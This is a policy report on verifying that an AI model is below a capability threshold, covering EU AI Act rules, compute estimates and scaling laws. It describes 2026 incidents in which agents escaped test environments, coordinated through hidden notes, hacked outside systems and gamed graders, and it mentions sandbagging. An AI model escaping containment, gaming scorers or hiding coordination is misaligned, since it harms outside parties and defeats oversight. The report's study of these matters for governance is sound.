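# Verifying that an AI model is below a capability threshold without testing the dangerous capability directly

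## What a below-threshold claim is, and why the direct test may be ruled out

A below-threshold claim is a claim that an AI model cannot reach a stated level of dangerous ability under stated conditions of use and modification. That level, called a capability threshold, is the point at which a law or a company's own policy treats a model as dangerous and imposes duties such as tighter security or a delayed release. The most direct way to check the claim is to have the model attempt the dangerous task, but sometimes evaluators cannot or should not run that test. A regulator then has to judge the claim on other evidence, which may include how the developer built and trained the model, how the model performs on safer tests, and whether the training records are true and complete.

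### Models, training and evaluation

Most of the models that concern regulators are large language models. A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and computes which token, usually a short word or part of a word, is likely to come next. Numbers called parameters, or weights, determine the function's behaviour, and a large model has billions of them. In pre-training, developers start with random parameters and gradually adjust them over trillions of tokens to improve the model's predictions. Fine-tuning is shorter training afterwards on narrower material. The model can learn by imitating worked examples, or by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and a scoring program determines which behaviour the training strengthens. Anyone who has a copy of the parameters can fine-tune the model, so a developer who publishes them gives up control over what others train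 the model to do.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). The totals for large models have more than twenty digits, so people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^24 (a one followed by 24 zeros). Developers can estimate the total before a training run begins.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, as distinct from what it tends to do. The result depends heavily on the tester. A model that fails a task when given a bare question may succeed when the tester words the question better, supplies a programming environment or lets it run for longer. Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, through prompting, tools or further training. Many recent evaluations test agents, which are models that run in a loop with tools such as a command line and can act on the results of their earlier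 steps. Programmers call the software around the model a scaffold or harness.

### Four obstacles to the direct test

A direct test involves performing the dangerous task, or creating or releasing the dangerous ability, to find out whether the ability is there. In some fields, running the test is itself harmful. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), a framework for arguing that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, gives the example of developing a bioweapon, which would be dangerous to attempt, and proposes that developers use safer proxy tasks instead. But doing well on a proxy task, such as writing a laboratory protocol, is different from completing the work. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol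 for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A separate trial put 153 participants in a laboratory and found no significant effect of AI on whether they completed the work, though it used models from mid-2025. The closer a biological test comes to completed laboratory work, the harder it is to justify.

Elicitation may also create the ability it is meant to detect. To rule out hidden abilities, Clymer and colleagues recommend that testers carry out the task themselves, record how they did it and fine-tune the model on the record. This is sound practice for a harmless proxy task, but for the dangerous task it means writing a course of instruction. If the course works, the tester ends up with a model that has the ability, whether or not the original did. The result is also hard to interpret, since the training may have uncovered an existing ability or taught a new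 one. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a similar experiment on a tendency instead of an ability. To learn what cheating during training does to a model, researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, deliberately trained one on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model attacked outside infrastructure and was willing to give advice on building bioweapons to satisfy a grader. The researchers kept the experiment safe by having another language model fake the results of every action, but they still had to create a model with the tendency they wanted to study.

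A regulator may also have to decide before there is a model to test. When a developer asks for permission to train, the regulator can examine only the planned architecture, data and compute budget. Clymer and colleagues write mainly about decisions to deploy a finished system, but they note that developers could adapt the framework to decide whether to continue training. Early answers are also useful because problems can begin during training, well before a formal evaluation.

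The test may also not stay contained. To measure the most a model can do, testers switch off the safeguards used in the public version and give the model hard problems. This is safe only if the test environment contains the model, and in 2026 several environments failed to do so.

### The test incidents of 2026

The largest failure took place at OpenAI in July. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must exploit software flaws and retrieve a hidden piece of data as proof. OpenAI had turned off the filters that block such activity in its products to estimate the models' maximum ability. The environment gave the models no direct internet access, but they got out through a previously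 unknown flaw in the server that supplied their software packages.

OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026), traces the incident to training runs in May, when agents that were supposed to work alone started leaving each other notes on the package server and found a way to reach the internet. The server failed under the load on 4 July. The security team rebuilt it, which happened to erase the notes, but the leaders who handled the outage did not know what the notes had been for. OpenAI restarted the evaluations, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board. By 11 July they were running commands on Hugging Face's machines. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, the same day agents gained administrator access to one of the company's own research clusters.

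Two details in this account bear on below-threshold claims. First, an internal research model drove most of the activity. OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its existing models, so size alone would not have set it apart. Second, the test design contributed to the activity. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that came up on the message board were among those 198. A test of the upper limit of ability has to include tasks at or beyond that limit, and these were the tasks on which agents looked for other ways to pass.

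METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI's offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the board, with more than 70,000 messages and files between them, and that about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI first wrote, in July, that the models were after the test solutions, but METR concluded that the attack served mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. OpenAI's August account fits METR's conclusion better. According to that account, most agents already had the correct flag by cheating, and carried on because they wrongly assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. METR's figures are estimates, because its data missed a small part of the traffic and the investigators had so much to read that they had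 to delegate much of it to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to begin searching its own records on 23 July. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that six of the 141,006 runs reviewed involved Claude models gaining unauthorised access to real systems, which belonged to three organisations in all. The models did not have to break out of their test environments, because a misunderstanding with an outside evaluation company had left the internet connection open. They had been told that there was no connection. One model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Another published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems before the public registry removed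 it. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and compromised one, then stopped when evidence emerged that the target was real.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reported a fourth case, from January, in transcripts that the July review had missed. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had meanwhile reported an incident in its own testing, in which a Claude model that had deliberately been given internet access took unauthorised actions online.

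By the end of August Anthropic had resumed internal and external cyber evaluations, though some high-risk training environments were still on hold. Outside testers of its unreleased models must now seal the environment and verify the seal before each evaluation, state in every prompt what is out of bounds, confirm that the tasks can be solved, and monitor runs live, with the ability to stop them. The incidents have made direct cyber tests slower and more expensive, but have not ruled them out permanently. A regulator can no longer assume that a test on a simulated network harms nobody outside it.

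### Wording a claim that someone can check

The numbers from here on describe a fictitious model. It is a transformer, the standard architecture for language models, with 30 billion parameters in 60 layers, which process each token in sequence. It is dense, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every token. Its developer trained it on 6 trillion tokens and makes two claims to a regulator. Claim A is that the model cannot complete, unaided, a simulated network attack that takes an expert about 20 hours. Claim B is that it lacks specialist biological knowledge of a kind the regulator has specified.

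Neither claim gives enough detail to be checked. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with modern defences and no planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run, and GPT-6 Astra took 42.6 hours and $429. Both succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI noted that the models' safeguards were off, no human defenders were watching, one of the standard Windows protections did not work in the simulation, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than intended. Better scaffolding, a bigger budget or a human steering the agent could each have raised the results. "GPT-5.6 Sol cannot break into Zero Energy" is therefore true only for the tools, budget and help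 the model had in this test, and a claim that doesn't specify such conditions can't be judged true or false.

CSIS advises testers to name the harmful outcome, the actor and what that actor already has, and then to ask which bottleneck the model removes and which human steps remain. The same model can help a novice a lot and a state laboratory very little, or the reverse. Claim A avoids some of this dependence on the user by specifying that the model acts alone, but a regulator worried about skilled criminals with an AI assistant would need a separate claim.

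The success rate also needs care. Suppose the claim is that the model succeeds in at most one attempt in ten. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts could then succeed at least once with probability as high as 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. The claim should instead limit the total budget and state the chance of any success within it. The two claims might read as follows, with invented figures throughout.

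| Condition | Claim A | Claim B |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Take control of a simulated company network that takes an expert about 20 hours to break into | Answer questions from a closed list in one specialist area of biology |
| Success | Less than a 10 percent chance of even one success within the budget | Scores no better than biology graduates without training in that area |
| Who acts | The model alone, after the first instruction | Any user |
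| Tools | A standard attack machine and the best publicly available agent software | None, and no outside documents |
| Money | $5,000 of running costs over all attempts | $5,000 of running costs for the whole list |
| Further training | Up to 1 percent of the original training compute, on any public data | Up to 1 percent of the original training compute, on data that do not contain the listed knowledge |
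| Until when | 12 months after the decision | 12 months after the decision |

The row on further training matters most. If a claim allowed unlimited retraining, it would be false of nearly any model, since somebody with enough data and compute could add the missing ability. But it has to allow some retraining, or it would be of little use once the parameters were public and others could retrain the model. Claim B also has to exclude outside documents, because a model with a search engine can look up information that its parameters do not hold. The last row limits how long the claim holds, because agent software improves while the model stays the same. When the period runs out, the developer has to make the case again.

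### Why "cannot" is harder to support than "can"

A tester needs only one working method to show that a model can do something, but showing that it cannot requires ruling out every method, including prompts nobody has written and software nobody has built. Logicians call the second kind of claim a universal negative. AISI therefore presented the Zero Energy results as the models' minimum ability and expected the true level to be higher, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

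Clymer and colleagues use the term "inability argument" for a case that a model cannot do something, and they list ways a model's failure on a test can mislead. The prompt may have been poor, or a more advanced system might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. They regard fine-tuning on human demonstrations as the best available check, but it can also miss a capability. The model might be able to do the task in a way the demonstrations do not cover, the examples may be too few or too similar, the optimisation may fail, and a sufficiently advanced system might resist the training. They add that the assumptions behind the method are poorly understood. Testers must also be roughly as inventive as the people who would misuse the model, who have more time to try.

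Even when none of this applies, a model may fail repeatedly by chance. If it fails n independent attempts in a row, its success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95 percent confidence. After twelve failures, that limit is 22 percent. If one attempt at Claim A's task costs $500, the budget covers ten attempts, and the claim holds only if each attempt has no more than about a 1 percent chance of success. Showing that would take about 300 consecutive failures and cost about $150,000, and the result would apply to only one combination of prompt, tools and training.

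Stating the conditions narrows the claim from every method to those within $5,000, 1 percent of training compute and 12 months. That set is still too large to search completely, so the claim needs a margin between the model and the threshold to allow for methods the search missed.

### Outcomes and precursors

Rule writers must also choose whether the threshold names an outcome or something measurable that comes before it. A ban on AI "that could lead to human extinction" names an outcome. If only that outcome can settle whether a system was forbidden, the rule can't be applied until after the extinction it was meant to prevent, when nobody would be left to enforce it. Courts can work with vague definitions in other areas because society can absorb an occasional wrong verdict.

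Other fields regulate earlier in the chain of events that leads to harm. European data protection law allows fines for inadequate security even if nobody has broken in. Nuclear inspectors use fixed quantities of material, such as 8 kilograms for plutonium, and missile controls use a payload of 500 kilograms and a range of 300 kilometres. For AI, the counterparts would be abilities such as copying itself to new machines or acquiring resources without help, or an input such as training compute.

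The objection to precursors is that people can game them. Multinational companies arrange their taxes to stay just within the law, with audited books to prove it, and still defeat much of the law's purpose. A developer could likewise train a model with just under the limit on compute, then add ability by other means. Critics of the 1994 American ban on assault weapons complained that its list of features reflected how a rifle looked more than how dangerous it was, so equally powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. Economists call the general pattern Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure. A regulator with discretion to judge by a rule's purpose can close some of the gaps, but its decisions are then harder to predict.

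The objection is right about any single precursor, but outcome definitions still fail because they cannot be applied in advance. The objection does affect how much to trust each kind of evidence. The ability in Claim A is a precursor of harm, and training compute is a precursor of that ability. Compute is easier to measure than ability but also easier to game. The EU's AI Act makes the same tradeoff when it presumes "high-impact capabilities" from training compute.

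### Impossibility, comparison and extrapolation

There are three kinds of support for a below-threshold claim, and they differ in what could prove them wrong. One kind, the impossibility argument, identifies something the ability requires and shows that the model cannot have it. In nuclear physics, for example, a chain reaction cannot sustain itself below a critical mass. Nobody has found a comparable minimum for AI systems, but narrower impossibility arguments may still be possible. For instance, a model cannot recall an arbitrary fact that never appeared in its training data, although it may be able to infer a fact that follows from others.

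A developer can argue by comparison that a new model is no more capable than a reference model that has already been assessed, if the new model resembles it and has had less training. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy, for example, could support this argument for a smaller model of similar design. The argument inherits every weakness of the original assessment, including poor elicitation, and it depends on the two models being alike in the respects that matter. OpenAI's internal research model was similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, yet it was the one that drove the break-in at Hugging Face.

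Extrapolation extends a measured trend to a model or date without results. Clymer and colleagues suggest forecasting a model's ability from the relation between training compute and performance, and leaving a comfortable margin. Such forecasts do fail. For example, Engadget reports that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break it.

For the fictitious model, Claim A must rest mostly on comparison and extrapolation, because no known law determines how long an attack a 30-billion-parameter model can sustain. The argument for Claim B can come closer to showing that the capability is impossible, because the model has to get arbitrary details of a specialist subject from its training data, and the developer has a list of that data.

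## What existing rules accept as evidence

The EU's AI Act lets a developer argue that a model is below a threshold, even before the model exists. Models above the threshold are classed as "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and their developers must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

### The presumption and how a provider contests it

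Article 51 of the EU AI Act places a general-purpose model in the systemic-risk category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models in this category.

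The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission intends to apply the rule. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The Commission asks providers to estimate total training compute before the main pre-training run starts, since they have planned the run and allocated the hardware by then. If the estimate is above 10^25 FLOP, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks, give the figure to two significant digits and explain how it made the estimate. If the estimate is lower, the provider does not have to notify the Commission, but it must track its actual and expected compute throughout the model's life. The Commission counts any later training by the same provider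 as part of that life, so renaming a further-trained version does not restart the count. Different rules apply when another company modifies the model.

Article 52(2) lets the provider argue that its model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The provider can argue either that the model lacks high-impact capabilities or that it has them but they create no systemic risk. For the second argument, the Commission does not count existing or planned mitigations. A filter that blocks dangerous requests therefore cannot take a model out of the category, although the provider can count it towards its duty to reduce risk. This exclusion suits a below-threshold claim, which concerns what the model can do without safeguards.

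Filing arguments does not pause the provider's duties. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must show the provider a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the file. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the acceptance change substantially, or if it learns that the decision rested on seriously incomplete or misleading information. The Commission can then reverse its decision. Claims A and B would benefit from a similar condition, because they expire only after 12 months and a new round of training in the second month could make them false.

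### What the provider has to show

The provider must produce evidence against the presumption that its model has high-impact capabilities. The Commission asks whether the arguments are "sufficiently substantiated" and "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The provider therefore does not have to prove that the model could never have these capabilities, but pointing out that compute is an imperfect measure would not be enough.

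According to the European Commission, the provider should submit whatever it knows at the time about the model's achieved or anticipated capabilities, including actual or forecast benchmark results. A forecast can come from a scaling analysis, which extrapolates from the compute and scores of earlier or smaller models. The Commission also strongly advises providers to describe the model's design and training. The table relates each item on the Commission's list to the two claims about the fictitious model.

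| Evidence the Commission lists | Bearing on Claim A (the network attack) | Bearing on Claim B (the biology questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual or forecast benchmark results | Useful if the benchmark scores track success on long attacks | Useful if a benchmark covers closely related biology |
| Architecture, number of parameters, number of training examples | Allow an estimate of compute and a comparison with similar models | Indicate how much the model could have learned, but not which facts |
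| Data curation and processing | Weak, because ordinary programming text also teaches relevant skills | Strong, if the developer removed the specialist material and can prove it |
| Training techniques | Show whether the developer trained the model on long tasks with tools | Show whether later training could have added specialist material |
| Input and output modalities (text, images, sound) | Weak, because the model can carry out an attack through text commands alone | Show whether the model could have learned from scanned pages or diagrams |
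| Expected tool use | Relevant, but the claim covers tools the developer did not expect | None, because the claim excludes tools |
| Expected context length (how much text the model can take in at once) | Affects how much of a long attack the model can process at once | Weak, because the questions are short |

The items on tool use and context length both describe how the provider expects people to use the model, but an attacker can use it differently. Claim A covers use with the best publicly available agent software, so a developer's statement that it will sell the model only as a chat assistant does little to support the claim.

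A provider that files before training can offer only forecasts. Benchmark forecasts are easiest to make for broad tests with many earlier results, unlike a 20-hour network attack. A regulator considering Claim A would need a second argument connecting the forecast score to the model's ability to carry out the attack, and the guidelines do not prescribe one.

### A threshold that moves with the best models

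The Act compares a model with the most advanced ones, so the Commission sets no fixed level for "high-impact capabilities" and expects the level to change as capabilities increase and risks evolve. When it assesses a contested model, it will consider how far the compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, along with benchmark results and anything else that affects capability. A provider whose model is just over 10^25 FLOP therefore has a better chance of contesting successfully than one whose model exceeds it many times over.

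The relative definition is meant to keep the category small. The chairs of the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties, wrote in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they drafted its safety chapter assuming only about 5 to 15 providers would have systemic-risk duties. But more developers cross a fixed compute threshold as computing gets cheaper, and many of their models will be well behind the best. Someone who trained an equivalent of GPT-4, a 2023 model, today would trigger the presumption but could reasonably argue that the new model was not among the most advanced.

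A moving definition is a serious drawback for a below-threshold claim. GPT-6 Astra, which broke into AISI's simulated network, could in principle stop counting as one of the "most advanced" models once enough better models exist, while remaining just as able to attack a network. Improved defences may have made that ability less dangerous by then, but someone would have to show that separately. Claims A and B name fixed tasks, so progress by other developers cannot make either claim true.

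The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The European Parliament (2026) adopted its final position on 16 June, and the regulation entered into force on 27 July. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, the regulation postpones duties on high-risk AI systems, a separate category, but does not suspend or defer those on general-purpose models. The Commission can also adjust the 10^25 figure, or add benchmarks and other indicators, through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation.

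The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties, including with fines, on 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One group of requests covered safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training content. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

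### Comparison with a model already assessed

The EU also accepts arguments by comparison, but for a different purpose. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lets a provider do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. The provider makes the comparison separately for each risk, such as cyber attacks or biological weapons. The European Commission, which publishes the code, describes this chapter as relevant only to the small number of providers with systemic-risk duties.

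A safe reference model must meet three conditions. First, it must either have been on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025, or have gone through the Code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result and a report to the AI Office. Second, the provider must know enough about the model's architecture, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the provider's own models, but for another company's model only if the provider has all the information needed to do the full assessment itself, including the parameters. Third, there must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

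The new model must then pass a test with three parts:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on all relevant lightweight benchmarks. The provider may disregard small capability gains that do not materially increase the risk.
3. The provider knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, tendencies, safeguards or other characteristics that it could reasonably expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to believe that the risk is materially higher.

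For the second and third parts, and for its knowledge of the reference model, the provider must leave "a sufficiently wide safety margin" to cover measurement error and missing information, but the Code does not quantify this margin.

Checking the benchmark condition takes more data than one might expect. Suppose two models each answer about 60 percent of a 500-question benchmark correctly. If their answers are statistically independent, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between them extends about 6 percentage points in each direction, so equal scores are compatible with a real improvement of several points. Comparing the models question by question can narrow the interval. More questions would also help, unless both models already answer nearly all of them correctly, which leaves little room for a higher score.

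The first route to becoming a reference model is the weakest part of the test. A model qualifies partly because it was already on sale in July 2025, even if nobody has assessed it by the Code's methods. A provider could then show rigorously that its new model resembles an old one whose abilities are poorly understood. Small increases in capability could also add up if each new model became the reference for the next. A regulator can avoid both problems by requiring providers to compare every new model with a fully assessed one.

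If the new model passes this comparison, which relies on evidence the provider itself produces, the provider no longer has to arrange independent evaluation before release or give outside evaluators free access afterwards. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model passes for every risk the provider has identified, the provider can also skip the six-monthly updates that the Code otherwise requires for the provider's most capable models. It must still identify the risks, run the benchmarks and explain to the AI Office how the new model and the reference model meet the criteria.

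If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another suitable one or to carry out everything it had skipped. A reference model might lose its status because an incident revealed an ability that its assessment had missed. Samwald and colleagues leave a long gap here, since the new model could stay on the market for those six months even though the comparison supporting it had already failed. Claim A could instead lapse as soon as its reference model was shown to have the ability.

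The test also measures risk, whereas a below-threshold claim is about capability. A reference model may present acceptable risk because of good safeguards, and the new model may pass because it has the same ones. Mitigations therefore count in a model's favor under the Code, unlike under the Article 52(2) procedure. A regulator could use the test to support Claim A only by comparing both models without safeguards. The reference model would also have to be known to fail at the attack, because a model that presents acceptable risk may still succeed at it.

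The Code also exempts a model from its security requirements if the model is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. Guarding the weaker model against theft would do little good, since a thief could download a more capable one. But this comparison shows only how much danger the model adds, and both models might be able to carry out the attack in Claim A.

### Compute as a trigger, and permission before training

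California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use training compute only to decide which models the law covers. Both set the line at 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure, and require no evidence from developers below it. SB 53 counts later fine-tuning toward the total and applies its heaviest duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Covered developers must publish safety documents and report serious incidents under both laws. Neither law has an equivalent of Article 52(2), so a developer above the line cannot avoid these duties by showing that its model is weak.

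This makes the laws simpler to apply, but they produce no evidence about whether a particular model is below a capability threshold. That is reasonable for duties such as publishing a safety plan, which place little burden on the developer of a harmless model, but it would be harder to defend if exceeding the legal threshold meant a ban.

*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes a much stricter system, modelled mainly on how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft types. A developer planning to use more than 10^26 FLOP would need permission from a federal regulator before training. Its application would specify the architecture, training data, planned deployment, number of operations at each stage of training, safety measures and data-centre security. The developer would also predict how the model will perform at a series of checkpoints (saved intermediate versions), with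 a range for each prediction. The regulator would probably refuse permission if it found the reasoning behind the predictions unconvincing.

During training, the developer would evaluate each checkpoint and compare the results with its predictions. A result outside the predicted range would require a new forecast and might lead to tighter security. The regulator could halt the run in extreme cases, for example if the model matched the best existing models a third of the way through training and was still expected to improve a lot. Developers would have reason to forecast carefully, because an overestimate would bring expensive precautions and an underestimate could lead to a pause.

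The scheduled checkpoints are an advantage over the EU procedure because the regulator would learn early if the forecast was failing. Under Article 52(2), a provider that files before training also submits a forecast, but the duty to notify again depends on the provider recognising that something has changed. The checkpoints cover only what the benchmarks measure, however. *Certified Safe* acknowledges that the usual way of forecasting benchmark scores may miss emergent capabilities, which appear abruptly as models grow. The ability to carry out Claim A's attack could emerge this way, since the attack requires success at many steps in a row.

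Permission to deploy would depend on a list of requirements, each with an experiment to demonstrate it. FAA requirements are very specific. For example, a twin-engine aircraft must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent from 400 feet above the take-off surface. *Certified Safe* offers no such list for AI and says an adequate one would probably be longer than the report itself. For some dangerous abilities, the best experiment may be a direct test that the regulator cannot run. The developer would then have to rely on forecasts and safer tests even after training.

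The 10^26 line can miss capable models because developers can reach a given level of ability with smaller models as methods improve. *Certified Safe* notes that Gopher, the best language model of 2021, had 280 billion parameters but performed worse than Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from late 2023. The proposal would therefore let the regulator review some models below the line, such as those with an unusual architecture or unusually high projected capabilities, but the regulator would first have to know about them.

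### The example model under the EU procedure

Training the fictitious model took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, by a standard estimate from its 30 billion parameters and 6 trillion tokens. This is roughly a ninth of the amount that triggers the EU presumption and a ninetieth of the amount that triggers the American laws. Its developer would not have to give notice under Article 52 or rebut the presumption. Even with the retraining that Claims A and B allow, the total would stay far below 10^25 FLOP.

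Some duties would still apply, because the Commission ordinarily treats a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 FLOP. The developer would have to keep technical documentation, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, though models released under a free and open-source licence are exempt from some documentation duties. A regulator could use the summary as a starting point for checking Claim B, but it would not settle the claim, because it could describe the main sources accurately and still omit the few documents that contain the listed knowledge.

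A model below the compute threshold can still fall into the systemic-risk category, because the Act also covers any model that actually has high-impact capabilities. The Commission can place a model in the category on its own initiative, or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists, if it finds that the model has equivalent capabilities or impact. But developers have no duty to submit forecasts or benchmark results for models below the threshold, so the Commission may never receive the evidence that a small model is surprisingly capable.

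If the developer voluntarily submitted the evidence listed in the guidelines, it could probably show that a 30-billion-parameter model with this much training is not among the most advanced. That would not settle Claim A, because a model that is far from the best might still be capable of the attack. It would not settle Claim B either, because a weak model can recall a specialist fact that appeared often enough in its training data.

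The developer could get closer to establishing Claim A by using the Code's comparison test, if it could find a suitable reference model. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in AISI's simulated network, but an outside developer lacks the parameters and training details that the Code requires for a comparison. The developer would need a model that had failed at a similar attack after serious elicitation, and that was either its own or one whose makers had shared enough information. It would also have to show that 1 percent of further training and the best public agent software would not remove the difference between the two models. Because the Code compares single versions of models, passing its test would still not fully establish Claim A, which covers every version that someone could make within the claim's limits.

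## Bounding capability from training compute

A developer can estimate the fictitious model's training compute, about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, from two numbers known before training starts. A developer who argues from compute wants to turn that estimate into a design-level ceiling, an upper limit on capability inferred from how the model was built and trained, not from its test results. To do so, the developer first has to infer from the compute how well the model predicts text, which is fairly reliable. A below-threshold claim also depends on inferring particular skills from how well the model predicts text, and that inference often fails.

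### Estimating the compute

For each token, a dense transformer multiplies every parameter by an input value and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2 operations per parameter. In training, this forward pass produces a prediction. A backward pass then works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error. It takes about 4 operations per parameter per token: 2 to trace the error back through the layers and 2 to calculate the change to the parameter itself. For N parameters and D training tokens, the total compute C is therefore

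C ≈ 6 × N × D.

With N = 3 × 10^10 and D = 6 × 10^12, training the fictitious model took 1.08 × 10^24 FLOP.

The formula leaves out some computation, including the comparisons a transformer makes between the tokens in a text. The compute needed for these comparisons grows with the square of the text's length, so training on very long documents takes more compute than the formula predicts. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), the paper that introduced DeepMind's Chinchilla model, checks the formula against a fuller count for six models with up to 6.8 billion parameters. The fuller count is 0.99 to 1.10 times the formula's result.

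The European Commission accepts the formula for large dense transformers, and also a calculation from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U.

Here N is the number of chips, L the running time in seconds, H each chip's peak speed in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that peak the chips achieve. In the Commission's worked examples, an Nvidia H100 chip has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second and runs at half that speed. At that rate, 1,000 H100s would need about 25 days to train the fictitious model. U is usually the least certain input. If the chips ran at 40 percent of their peak instead of 50, they would produce a fifth less compute in those 25 days.

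The formula uses records of the model and its data, while the hardware calculation uses records of chips and time. A regulator can ask for both estimates, since a large gap between them would suggest an error or undeclared training. The Commission lets providers use any method that they judge accurate to within 30 percent. With that margin, the fictitious model's true total could be between about 0.76 and 1.40 × 10^24 FLOP. That uncertainty does not matter when the legal threshold is 10^25 FLOP, but it would matter under a proposed treaty, discussed below, that sets the threshold at 10^24.

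### From compute to loss

Developers measure how well a model predicts text by its loss. For each token in a sample, they take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and calculate the negative of its natural logarithm. The loss is the average of these values, so a lower loss means better predictions. Loss falls smoothly as parameters and data increase, and researchers call this regularity a scaling law. The Chinchilla version is

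L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because text is never fully predictable. The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third shrinks as the training data grow. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For the fictitious model they give

L = 1.69 + 0.111 + 0.109 = 1.91.

A model with this loss gives the correct next token a geometric average probability of about 15 percent. If the developer had instead used 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, with about three times as many parameters and tokens, the law would predict a loss of about 1.85. That is 0.06 lower and corresponds to a probability of about 16 percent.

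The published constants are too imprecise to measure such a small distance. Rounding the two exponents to two decimal places can alone shift the result by up to 0.03. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the original data from the published plots and found that the constants did not fit it. The fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had biased the predictions. Confidence intervals as narrow as those reported would have required more than 600,000 experiments, but the original team probably ran fewer than 500. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) nevertheless confirms Chinchilla's advice on how to divide compute between parameters and data.

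The general shape of the law is therefore more reliable than any figure calculated from the published constants. The constants also describe one dataset and one training method. A developer who relies on this argument should fit the law to a series of its own smaller models and show that the fitted law correctly predicted the loss of a larger one.

### The weak link from loss to a skill

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and only a tiny part of that text is about breaking into networks, so two models could have almost the same loss but differ a lot in their ability to do it.

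Researchers disagree about how abruptly skills emerge as models grow. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described sudden jumps, and in 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that such jumps can come from how evaluators score the test. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps and the model has to get every one right. If its success rate per step rises steadily from 70 to 80, 90 and 95 percent, its chance of completing the attack rises from less than 0.1 percent to about 1, 12 and 36 percent. An evaluator who records only completed attacks would see a long run of failures and then sudden success, and would miss the steady progress that scoring each step reveals.

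*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) points out that some jumps remain even with better scoring. On some tasks, the relation between scale and performance changes at a certain point, so results from smaller models can't predict what larger ones will do. A regulator considering Claim A should ask for step-by-step scores, which give earlier warning, but should not assume they rule out a jump.

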